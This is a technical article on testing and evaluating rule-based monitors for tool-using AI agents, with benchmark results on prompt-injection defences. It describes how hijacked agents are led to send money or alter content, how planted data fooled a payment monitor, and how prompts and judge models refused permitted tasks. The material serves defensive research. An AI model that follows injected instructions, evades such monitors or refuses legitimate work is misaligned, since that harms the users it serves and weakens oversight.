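Somebody who knows what a rule is for can write short sessions and decide in advance what should happen. For the payments agent, they might include these:

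| Session | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Look up A-17, then transfer $5,000 to A-17 | Nothing blocked |
| Look up A-17, then transfer $5,001 to A-17 | Rule 2 blocks call 2 |
| Look up A-17, then transfer $10 to B-40 | Rule 3 blocks call 2 |
| Email an outsider, then read a confidential record | Nothing blocked |
| Read a confidential record, then email an outsider | Rule 1 blocks call 2 |
| Read a confidential record, then email a colleague | Nothing blocked |
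| Look up A-17, request $4,000 that the bank rejects, then request $2,000 | Depends on whether the cap counts requests or successes |

Half of these sessions should pass. Without them, a policy that blocked every call would do well on the test. The sessions also come in pairs with a single difference, so there is only one thing to investigate when a verdict is wrong.

The expected result includes both the blocked call and the rule that blocks it. If it included only the call and whoever wrote the $5,001 test forgot the lookup, Rule 3 would still block the transfer, and the test would pass even if Rule 2 didn't work.

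The last session is useful because it has no obvious answer, so the company has to decide what the cap means before an agent handles a real invoice that raises the same question.

A developer can run such a collection automatically whenever somebody changes the policy, and reject the change if any verdict differs from the expected one. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation & Testing* gives a script for this, and its example shows why checking totals is a poor test. The sample session has five calls, but the printed summary covers only four, with three allowed, none denied and one needing approval. The missing call is probably the one that adds a product to the cart, because its rule requires a user role that the session doesn't supply. Comparing the verdicts call by call would have revealed the omission.

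### Recorded sessions

Handwritten tests tend to leave out the repeated lookups, misspelled supplier names and retries after errors that occur in real agent sessions. A policy that passes these tests may therefore block some ordinary work. The easiest way to check is to replay production traces against the policy.

The *Replay Engine Model*, from the documentation for another policy tool, CapFence, describes replay as applying a chosen policy to a recorded event to get a new verdict. Replay doesn't run the model again, so the same event and policy should always give the same verdict. It also can't restore anything missing from the original record. If the payments company stored requests without results, it could replay Rule 2 over last month's sessions but not Rules 1 and 3.

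Recorded traces are less useful for testing how a policy handles attacks, because most companies have few attacks on record. If a rule blocks nothing in a month of harmless sessions, it may be correct, or it may contain a misspelled field name that keeps it from ever blocking anything. Simulating a single hand-written attack that the rule should block can show which is true.

### Generated sessions

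A program can also generate every possible session up to some length. With four tools, there are 4 sessions of one call, 16 of two, 64 of three, 256 of four and 1,024 of five, or 1,364 in all. These are only sequences of tool names. The payments agent's rules also depend on arguments and results, so the program needs a few values for each tool:

| Tool | Variants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_account` | Returns A-17 or B-40 | 2 |
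| `transfer_funds` | $2,000 or $5,000, to A-17 or B-40 | 4 |
| `read_record` | Ordinary or confidential | 2 |
| `send_email` | To a colleague or an outsider | 2 |

That makes 10 variants of a call and 111,110 sessions of up to five calls. Every longer session extends a shorter one, so a simulator that saves the state after each call needs only one new check per session. Tiffany and colleagues measured under a millisecond per check when no AI judge was involved. At that speed, the whole set takes less than two minutes, and less if the program drops every session that continues past a blocked call.

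There are too many expected verdicts to write out (111,110), so the developer writes a separate test of the finished session. For Rule 2, the test adds up the transfers that the policy allowed and reports any session where the total exceeds $5,000. This finds policies that are too loose. To find policies that are too strict, the test must also check that the first blocked call would have broken a rule.

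The weakness is the limit on session length. Five calls are enough to exceed the cap with a lookup and three transfers of $2,000, but an agent that pays $500 at a time needs a lookup and eleven transfers. The developer can get around this by lowering the cap to $1,000 in the test, as long as the policy treats the cap as a simple number.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Before changing a policy, a company can run the old and new versions over the same traces. ai-tool-guard's documentation shows how to do this, but its example compares only the number of denials. If the two versions each denied one call in a session, but different calls, the example's code would label the new version "more permissive", because it uses that label whenever the new version doesn't deny more calls.

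CapFence reports the change for each request. In its example, the old policy requires approval for payments above $1,000 and the new one denies payments above $2,500. The new policy is stricter for a recorded payment of $5,000, which changes from "require approval" to "deny". But a payment of $2,000 might now go through without approval if the new rule replaces the old one and no other rule covers smaller payments. Testing only the $5,000 payment would miss this, so a comparison should include values below, between and above the old and new versions of every limit that changed.

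With stateful rules, comparing two policies on the same session is reliable only up to the first call on which they disagree. Suppose the payments company considers lowering its cap from $5,000 to $3,000. In the six-call session, the new policy blocks call 3, which the old one allowed. The simulator should report that difference and stop, because the agent might not have read the confidential record in call 4 if its second transfer had failed.

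Loosening a rule causes a different problem. With a cap of $7,000, the new policy would allow call 5, but the trace contains no result for that call because the tool never ran. The developer can supply a stub result and see how the policy treats one possible continuation. To find out what the agent would have done, the developer would have to run it again, preferably with simulated tools.

If the two versions run at the same time, as in ai-tool-guard's example, they also need separate state. If a developer kept the running total in one shared variable, each version would add its transfers to the other's total, and both could appear to hit the cap when their own transfers had reached only half of it.

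### Log-only operation on live traffic

A company can also test a new policy on live calls by logging its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings for this on AgentCore. One applies to a single policy, which the gateway evaluates and logs while still enforcing all the others. The other applies to the whole policy engine and turns off enforcement of every policy in it. The single-policy setting is safer for an agent that already handles money.

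AgentCore counts how often a log-only policy matches a request (`LogOnlyMatches`) and how often enforcing it would have changed the decision (`LogOnlyDecisionFlips`). AWS treats a sustained zero in `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` as the sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. AgentCore also counts incomplete evaluations, which is worth checking before trusting a zero.

For a rule about history, the number of changed decisions can be too high. The calls that the rule would have blocked still run, and they become part of the history that it reads. Suppose Rule 2 is in log-only mode and the agent makes four transfers:

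| Transfer | Log-only verdict | Verdict if enforced |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Allow | Allow |
| $2,000 | Allow | Allow |
| $2,000 | Would block, total $6,000 | Block |
| $500 | Would block, total $6,500 | Allow, total $4,500 |

The log shows two changed decisions, but enforcement would have blocked only the $2,000 transfer. As in a simulation, only the first would-be block in each session is good evidence. A company that wants to know how many tasks a new rule would disrupt should count the sessions that contain a would-be block rather than individual requests.

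A count of zero can also be misleading. If a plain permit already allows every transfer, adding Rule 3 as a second permit changes no decision, because a call needs only one permit. The count stays at zero and the new rule looks safe, but it will have no effect until the company removes the plain permit.

New rules that depend on each other are also hard to test in log-only mode. AgentCore combines each log-only policy with the active policies but not with other log-only policies. Suppose a new lookup tool and the transfers that depend on it have only log-only permits. The gateway denies the lookup, so no account enters the history and the permit for transfers never matches. A simulator can test both rules together.

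Log-only mode can also have side effects. AWS ends open sessions whenever somebody adds or updates a temporal policy, and its documentation makes no exception for log-only policies. Going by that description, adding a new rule in log-only mode would reset the running totals for rules already in force.

### A rule that works backwards

A few short tests can catch a serious mistake in a rule that looks reasonable. One of the requirements in AWS's private bank walkthrough from August 2026 is that an agent should lose the ability to trade or rebalance a portfolio after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. As reposted on the AI Hub of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, the rule has this form, with the resource names shortened:

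```
permit (principal,
        action in [execute_trade, rebalance_portfolio],
        resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 15m
    interact_advisor::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

A `permit` with an `unless` block applies only when the block's condition is false. Three minutes after the adviser's last contact, the condition is true, so the permit doesn't apply and the gateway denies the trade by default. After 20 minutes, the condition is false and the permit applies, so the rule lets the agent trade only while the adviser is away.

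The walkthrough prints a table of expected verdicts beside the rule. Running those cases with this rule alone gives the opposite answer for both trades:

| Case | Printed verdict | Result of the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trade 3 minutes after contact | Allow | Deny |
| Trade 20 minutes after contact | Deny | Allow |
| Price check 20 minutes after contact | Allow | Deny, unless another rule permits it |

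The reposted copy has some damaged characters, such as dollar signs where the commands need backslashes. Such damage wouldn't turn one keyword into another, but AWS's original page may have a corrected rule.

An even shorter test shows how dangerous the rule would be in use. The agent's first call in a new session is a $1 million trade. The permit applies because there has been no contact with the adviser. The walkthrough's other trading rules are also permits, so none of them would stop the trade.

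Testing only the complete set of rules might hide the error. A $15,000 trade three minutes after contact would pass because the approval rule permits any trade under $25,000, so the verdict would match the printed table for the wrong reason. A developer should test each rule alone as well as with the others, and check which rule produced the verdict.

Either of two one-word changes could correct the rule. Changing `unless` to `when` gives the right verdicts for trades if this is the only rule, but the approval rule could still permit a small trade after 20 minutes. Changing `permit` to `forbid` is better because it would also block that trade. The bank would then need one `permit` rule for trades and another for price checks.

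The corrected rule still depends on an event called `interact_advisor`, which isn't among the five tools the walkthrough lists. If no such tool exists, the history never contains the event and the agent can never trade. If the agent can call the tool without a reply from the adviser, it can renew its own permission. Testing the rule in a session with a realistic list of tools would reveal both possible problems.

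#### Tests that miss the difference

Other tests in the walkthrough are too weak to catch mistakes in their rules. For example, the written requirement allows market prices to be up to one minute old, but the rule allows only 30 seconds. The printed cases use prices that are four seconds and two minutes old, and the requirement and the rule give the same answers for both. A test with a 45-second-old price would reveal the mistake, because the requirement allows that price and the rule rejects it.

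The test cases for the rule on buying and selling don't match the rule. As described in words, the rule forbids the agent to buy a security and then sell it at a loss. The code restricts sales that follow a purchase in the last 24 hours, but every printed test case is a purchase that follows a sale, with a cut-off somewhere between two and seven minutes. Somebody seems to have changed the rule without changing its tests, or the tests without changing the rule. The printed rule also has an extra closing brace, so a syntax checker should reject it.

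The code applies two limits incorrectly when a value equals the limit. The session cap allows a total of up to $60,000, but the code rejects a total of exactly $60,000. Only trades over $25,000 are supposed to need approval, but the code also requires it for a trade of exactly $25,000. Both errors make the code stricter than intended, and they are easy to overlook because none of the printed cases uses the exact amount.

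### Translating written rules into Dogwood

AWS also offers a service in which a language model translates a company's written rules into Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

1. The service splits the document into single rules. A sentence that limits both the hours and the size of refunds contains two requirements.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express or AgentCore can't enforce, such as a ban on wire transfers on bank holidays or a daily limit across several sessions.
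3. It translates the others, using a list of the agent's tools with their inputs and outputs.
4. A program checks whether each policy follows Dogwood's syntax and uses names that exist. If not, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

AWS points out that the last step checks a policy's form, not its intent. It can miss errors like the backwards trading rule, which is valid Dogwood and would pass as long as its tools exist. The service returns each policy beside the sentence it came from, and a person has to judge whether they match.

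AWS's advice on wording is mostly about details that a translator would otherwise have to guess. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three to one account. "After a transfer" could refer to an attempt or a success. Units can also be misread. If a rule permits refunds up to $2,500 but the tool counts in cents, a limit of 2,500 blocks anything above $25. A tester can check each of these choices with a session for which the two readings give different verdicts.

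One of AWS's translations of a written rule into a policy seems to fail such a test. The rule allows at most three refund *attempts* on an account within an hour. The policy counts `request` events, and the article says a denied refund still counts. But according to AWS's documentation for AgentCore, the history records a `request` only for an authorised call, and a denied call appears as an `error`.

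Suppose the agent requests a $3,000 refund, which a $2,500 limit blocks, and then requests three $100 refunds on the same account. The written rule forbids the last refund because it is the fourth attempt. The generated policy doesn't block it, because it leaves out the denied refund and counts only three requests, including the current one. Counting `error` events as well would include the denied refund, but a refund that failed after authorisation would then count twice, because it produces both a request and an error. The bank might do better to change the written rule to count "authorised requests".

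A company can reduce the risk of a plausible mistranslation by writing its test sessions before reading the Dogwood policy, because someone who has just read a policy may unconsciously choose cases that it handles. The compliance staff who wrote the rule can also write the tests, since each test only needs to describe what the agent does and what should happen.

Automated reasoning can also check the translated rules when they are plain Cedar, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. However, it can't determine whether the bank meant $2,500 or $25,000.

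### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, the service introduced in December 2026 that drafts policies from a company's documents and logs, combines replay with automated reasoning. According to Help Net Security, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block before accepting it. This could reveal the mistake in the backwards trading rule, because the blocked calls would include ordinary trades made soon after contact with the adviser, unless another rule permitted them.

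A list of blocked calls is less useful for spotting a rule that is too loose, because the calls such a rule wrongly allows aren't on the list. The reviewer would also need to see the calls that the current policy blocked and the new one would allow.

Testing can also be circular. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Greenlight infers some rules from agents' earlier behaviour. A rule drafted from a set of logs will probably fit those logs, so blocking few of the calls in them is weak evidence in its favour. The company should reserve some sessions for testing only. The logs may also contain mistakes. If the payments agent has been emailing confidential figures to a supplier for months without anyone noticing, a rule based on its past behaviour might permit that.

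Greenlight's automated reasoning also covers cases outside the recorded sessions. It searches for conflicts between rules. It also searches for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended, according to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026). When it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns the path as a counterexample, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. A developer could add that path to the hand-written tests so that later versions of the policy have to block it.

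If the search finds no such path, the result is a proof, which is stronger than any number of passed tests. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, told the company's re:Invent conference that the mathematics leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. According to Computertrends, AWS cautions that a proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has described. A proof could show that the payments agent never pays an account without a lookup, but the agent could still pay a criminal whose account number someone had put in the supplier database.

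These articles also don't say how much of a session's history the proofs take into account. Computertrends describes a search through combinations of tool calls, which suggests that the search considers their order. But Cedar's analysis tools didn't support Dogwood's temporal conditions when AWS released the language in August, and none of the articles mentions a change. Until AWS documents which temporal rules Greenlight's proofs can cover, a company that relies on running totals or one-time approvals still needs its own test sessions.

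## Measured effects on attacks and on legitimate work

A company can use its own test sessions to check whether a policy works as its author intended, but not to determine how many real attacks the policy would stop or how much ordinary work it would disrupt. Researchers estimate both by running policies on shared benchmarks.

### AgentDojo and Toolathlon

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. Each environment gives the agent 11 to 28 tools, and most tasks take no more than five turns. AgentDojo supplies attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and hides the attacker's instructions in emails and other data. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 949 attack instances.

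Toolathlon has 108 tasks that take dozens of turns. The agent can use more than 600 tools across 32 applications, including GitHub and Notion. Toolathlon contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote one or two attacker goals for each task, 212 in all. One goal was to turn a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

### Attacks open to a fully hijacked agent

In a typical security test, researchers plant instructions in a tool's output and count how often the agent follows them. A low count may mean the policy works, or just that the model ignored the instructions. To measure Sapien's policies alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. They asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal.

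They decided each case as follows:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the attack sequence that AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
3. If neither applies, a model playing the attacker reads the policy and looks for a permitted route. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judge any remaining cases by hand.

They also assumed that the attacker could fool every model that answers one of the policy's yes-or-no questions about untrusted text.

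The baseline was an allowlist. For each task, a model chose which tools the agent could use, with no limits on their arguments or order. The researchers tested both methods with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Attack instances | Allowlist blocks | Sapien blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
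| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For example, if the user wants a summary of the inbox, leaving out the payment tool is enough to prevent a theft. On Toolathlon, the researchers aimed the attacks at tools and data that the task used, so an allowlist had much less to remove.

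Sapien's advantage comes partly from its policies' limits on arguments, some of which, such as a fixed email recipient, need no session history. The experiment didn't include a stateless policy with argument limits, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from state.

Attacks that depended on the meaning of text made up 82.1% of those Sapien left open on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the agent was allowed to write a file or message, and the attacker only needed to change its contents. One AgentDojo goal is simply to make the agent output a particular sentence, which a monitor of tool calls can't block because the sentence is in the agent's final answer. This goal accounts for 36% of the attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo.

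On Toolathlon, the other 16% came from policies that were looser than necessary. Often a policy named the right folder or GitHub repository but not the exact file, so the attacker could alter other files there. On AgentDojo, such mistakes caused only 1.8% of the open attacks. Another 16.1% used read-only tools that the policy had left unrestricted, for example to visit a web page of the attacker's choice. A stricter policy could block those visits but might stop an agent from looking up something it needed.

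### What Sapien costs in completed tasks and time

On AgentDojo without attacks, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. Agents with an allowlist completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. In the smaller four-model test, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

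A detailed policy can sometimes block less legitimate work than a simple one. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The allowlist didn't include `send_email` because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, so the task failed when the list required a reply. Once the agent had read the list, Sapien allowed it to send an email, but only to the list's sender.

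The larger drawback is that tasks take longer. On Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average task took 548 seconds without a policy, 577 with an allowlist and 679 with Sapien. Writing the policy took 148 of the 679 seconds. On tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent made 19.9% fewer planning calls to the model when it used Sapien, so the policy also seems to have given it a useful plan.

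AgentDojo's short tasks left little planning to save. The average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Sapien spent about two-thirds of its time writing the policy. The delay would therefore matter more for an assistant that handles many brief requests than for one that works for ten minutes at a time.

In these runs, the session continued after Sapien refused a call, so the agent could try another. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent found an acceptable alternative within one retry 84% of the time. On AgentDojo, it refused 54 calls in 388 runs, and only 17 of those refusals led to an allowed call. The refused call there was usually the payment or email the user had asked for, so the agent had no other way to finish.

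### Replaying old attacks through a monitor

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested much simpler rules on recorded sessions, without running an agent. The researchers converted each recorded call into an event and checked the events against five rules in metric first-order temporal logic. They ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for that logic, on the STAC attack chains, and their own checker on both STAC and AgentDojo. The two programs flagged the same cases on STAC.

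Each rule requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- disabling a protection;
- moving money;
- sending information out;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

A program sorted tools into these types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

The AgentDojo recordings came from GPT-4o with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 attacked sessions. The rules flagged 1,354 of these successful attacks (70.1%) and 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). But they also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo sessions, a *benign firing rate* of 29.3%.

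That rate is too high for a monitor that blocks calls. If a company had 1,000 sessions a day and one of them contained a successful attack, rules with these rates would raise about 293 false alarms and have a 30% chance of missing the attack. *Formal Runtime Verification* recommends the five rules only for choosing which sessions a person should review.

#### Why harmless sessions set off alarms

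A rule that requires approval can work only if the recording shows who approved what. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start, so the agent cannot propose a payment and wait for an answer. None of the benchmark's 68 tools is an approval tool either. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer, and a list of forbidden words would produce the same alarms.

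STAC does let the user reply, but only six of its 483 chains contain a call that looks like an approval. Neither benchmark records timestamps, so the researchers tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly gave the right answers on these logs, which shows that it can apply time limits but doesn't show that time limits catch real attacks.

The missing approvals are specific to these benchmarks. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

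The results also differ greatly between AgentDojo's environments:

| Environment | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, both the attacker and the customer want the agent to move money, so rules based on the type of action flag nearly everything. Travel tasks involve fewer payments and messages, and the rules miss most attacks there. The payments agent's work resembles the banking tasks, where these rules would be least usable.

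#### How early the warning comes

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, and a live monitor that checks calls before they run could still stop it. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

The early warnings are less impressive than they sound. The rules flag any risky type of action, so an early alarm may have been triggered by a payment the user requested. Blocking that payment would have interrupted the user's work before the attack began.

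STAC's attacks do their damage in the last tool call, so detection comes late. A rule fired at that call in 61.5% of the chains and earlier in only 11.8%.

#### Rules tied to a particular payee or recipient

The researchers then replaced two of the general rules with ones that depend on earlier data. The new payment rule, which resembles the payments agent's Rule 3, flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account data. The new email rule flags a message only if the recipient hasn't appeared in a contact list or similar record.

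| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payment rule nearly halved the false alarms but missed somewhat more attacks. The percentages for harmless sessions are imprecise because there were only 25 in banking and 46 in the workspace. With recordings from other models added, the payment rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking sessions, so the improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4o. But a company couldn't enforce a rule that stops a quarter of harmless sessions. For example, the rule flags every first payment to a new supplier. Rule 3 would let the agent look up the supplier first.

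Planting a single fake account line in the session stopped the payment rule from flagging 94.0% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. Changing the rule to accept only account numbers from the agent's own lookups reduced this to zero, without changing how many real attacks or harmless sessions it flagged. A test without planted lines would have given both versions of the rule the same score.

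### Replays with more information

Xiao and colleagues got far fewer false alarms when they tested their rule on AgentDojo recordings. The rule blocks an action if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output rather than from the user and isn't legitimate for the task. Across 22 models, it cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

The rule took the legitimate targets partly from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the changes that each task should make. A company wouldn't have such a list for a new request, so a person or model would have to work out the changes, as Sapien's policy generator is meant to do. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no harmful tool call but diverted the agent from its task or made it write something in its reply.

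Tether, the Google DeepMind system that checks what shell commands do, had stronger results on coding tasks. Sistla and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, one with 199 attacks and 218 harmless trajectories and the other with 145 attacks and 1,372 harmless trajectories. They used the same policy for every task and changed only the labels for sensitive files. Tether blocked every in-scope attack, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%.

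"In scope" excludes attacks that go through systems Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background programs, although Tether can block access to those altogether. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. Some false positives result from a deliberate choice to avoid missing leaks. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if it didn't.

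### Trials with a live agent

A replay can't show what an agent does after a refusal. Kamath and colleagues therefore ran Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is writing it, on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. They measured how often the agent followed the rules, and how often it completed the task without breaking any.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
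|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules 100% of the time. This is close to what the system's proof guarantees, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model in the table, and most for the weakest, which suggests that the refusals helped agents find a permitted way to finish. However, tasks completed by breaking a rule don't count towards these rates, which favours agents with a guardrail over unrestricted ones.

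The researchers also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails on three Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-32B, agents completed 37.4% of the retail tasks within the rules under AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules. They completed 9.6% under DynaGuard, which uses a second model as a judge, and this was worse than with no guardrail. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

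To test attacks, Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which a dishonest customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of the retail scenarios. With Agent-C, no agent did. This is a good result, but the test was small and the policy already contained the rules that these customers tried to break.

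On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, a session took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it, an increase of 44%.

#### LedgerAgent's mixed results

*LedgerAgent* compared ordinary tool-calling agents with agents that had a structured record of what they had read and, in three of the four areas, checks on proposed changes. The tests included no attackers, and each agent tried every task four times. The first figure in each table cell is the success rate for a single attempt, and the second is the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

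| Model and area | Ordinary agent | LedgerAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 57.5% / 24.6% | 70.6% / 41.2% |
| GLM-5, retail | 61.0% / 26.3% | 67.1% / 35.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 33.6% / 7.0% | 58.1% / 21.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, telecoms | 90.8% / 71.9% | 76.5% / 64.0% |
| GLM-5, telecoms | 80.3% / 50.9% | 75.9% / 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, telecoms | 81.8% / 53.5% | 74.8% / 58.8% |

The retail gains are large, and all three models also improved on the airline tasks. But in telecoms, every model became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, although two became more consistent. Customers in those tasks can change the shared data themselves, so the record may be out of date by the time a check reads it. The paper's analysis of failures suggests another cause. In 98.7% of the telecoms failures, the agent never took a required action, such as granting a permission, and a check on proposed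 calls can't correct that omission.

The checks also don't explain all of the gains. In telehealth, which had no checks, single-attempt success rose by 7.5 to 10 points for the three models. Showing the agent an orderly record evidently helped by itself, although there were only 20 telehealth tasks.

#### Prompts, judges and contracts on the same tasks

SOPBench, another customer-service benchmark, gives a cleaner comparison of different ways to enforce a company's procedure. It contains tasks that the procedure permits and tasks that it forbids. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

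| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the judge both prevented most forbidden actions, but partly by refusing legitimate ones. The prompt worked worst on long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed at least 77%. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

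This is the strongest evidence here that a monitor can enforce rules without hindering legitimate work, but the test conditions were favourable. SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints, which is much easier to turn into formal rules than a typical company handbook.

#### Ending the run or letting the agent continue

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested ways to respond when an agent breaks a rule. Seven models followed set procedures using simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In one setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. In another, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

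Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for the weakest. Ending the run was the worst setting for four of the seven, worse than no enforcement, because the agent had no chance to recover. The score counts unreached required steps against the agent, so it penalises ending a run early even if stopping prevented harm. The result supports refusing the call and continuing when an honest agent makes a mistake, but it doesn't settle what to do with a hijacked agent.

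### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It would be wrong to conclude that Agent-C, at 100%, is better than Sapien, at 93 to 95%, or that both beat the MonPoly rules at 70%. The figures count different things:

| Source | What the main percentage counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues | Attacks with no permitted route | All attack instances, with the agent fully hijacked |
| *Formal Runtime Verification* | Alarms | Attacks that had succeeded in old recordings |
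| Sistla and colleagues | Blocked attacks | Attack trajectories in scope |
| Kamath and colleagues | Sessions that broke no rule | All live sessions |
| *LedgerAgent* | Completed tasks | Live customer requests, without attackers |

The same policy would get different scores on different tests. Suppose it leaves a route open for 10 of 100 attacks, and 40 of the 100 deceive the model, regardless of which routes are open. On Sapien's test, the policy would be scored as blocking 90% of attacks. In a live test, about four attacks would succeed, so 96% would fail. With a model that only 10 of the attacks deceived, the live figure would rise to 99% under the same policy.

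The attack success rate for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defence also differs between studies. It is 28.9% in the recordings that *Formal Runtime Verification* replayed, which combine several kinds of attack, and 47.7% in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, which uses only the benchmark's main attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes 39.9% from the evaluation of Progent, a system that checks each call's tool and arguments.

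Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Its rules apply to individual calls, though a model can update them during a task. So a very low attack success rate on AgentDojo isn't by itself evidence that a policy needs the session's history. Progent's 1.0% also can't be compared with the 5 to 7% of attacks that Sapien leaves open, because Progent's figure counts every attack that GPT-4o ignored as prevented.

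Researchers don't always agree on when an attack has succeeded. *NOMOS* found that AgentDojo's automatic score can report a success when no harmful call ran. In the Slack tasks with a Llama model, the score put the attack success rate at 10.5%, although the monitor had let none of the attackers' calls through. The score also missed harm in nine workspace cases, where the agent carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports both AgentDojo's rate and a second one that counts an attack as failed if the policy denied all the calls that served the attacker's goal.

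*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses another method that doesn't depend on the attack fooling the model. It inserts the attacker's tool call into a live session after the agent's first legitimate call. This works only when the attacker's goal involves a tool call, so the test covers 609 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs. It excludes attacks that ask only for a sentence in the reply, which count against Sapien.
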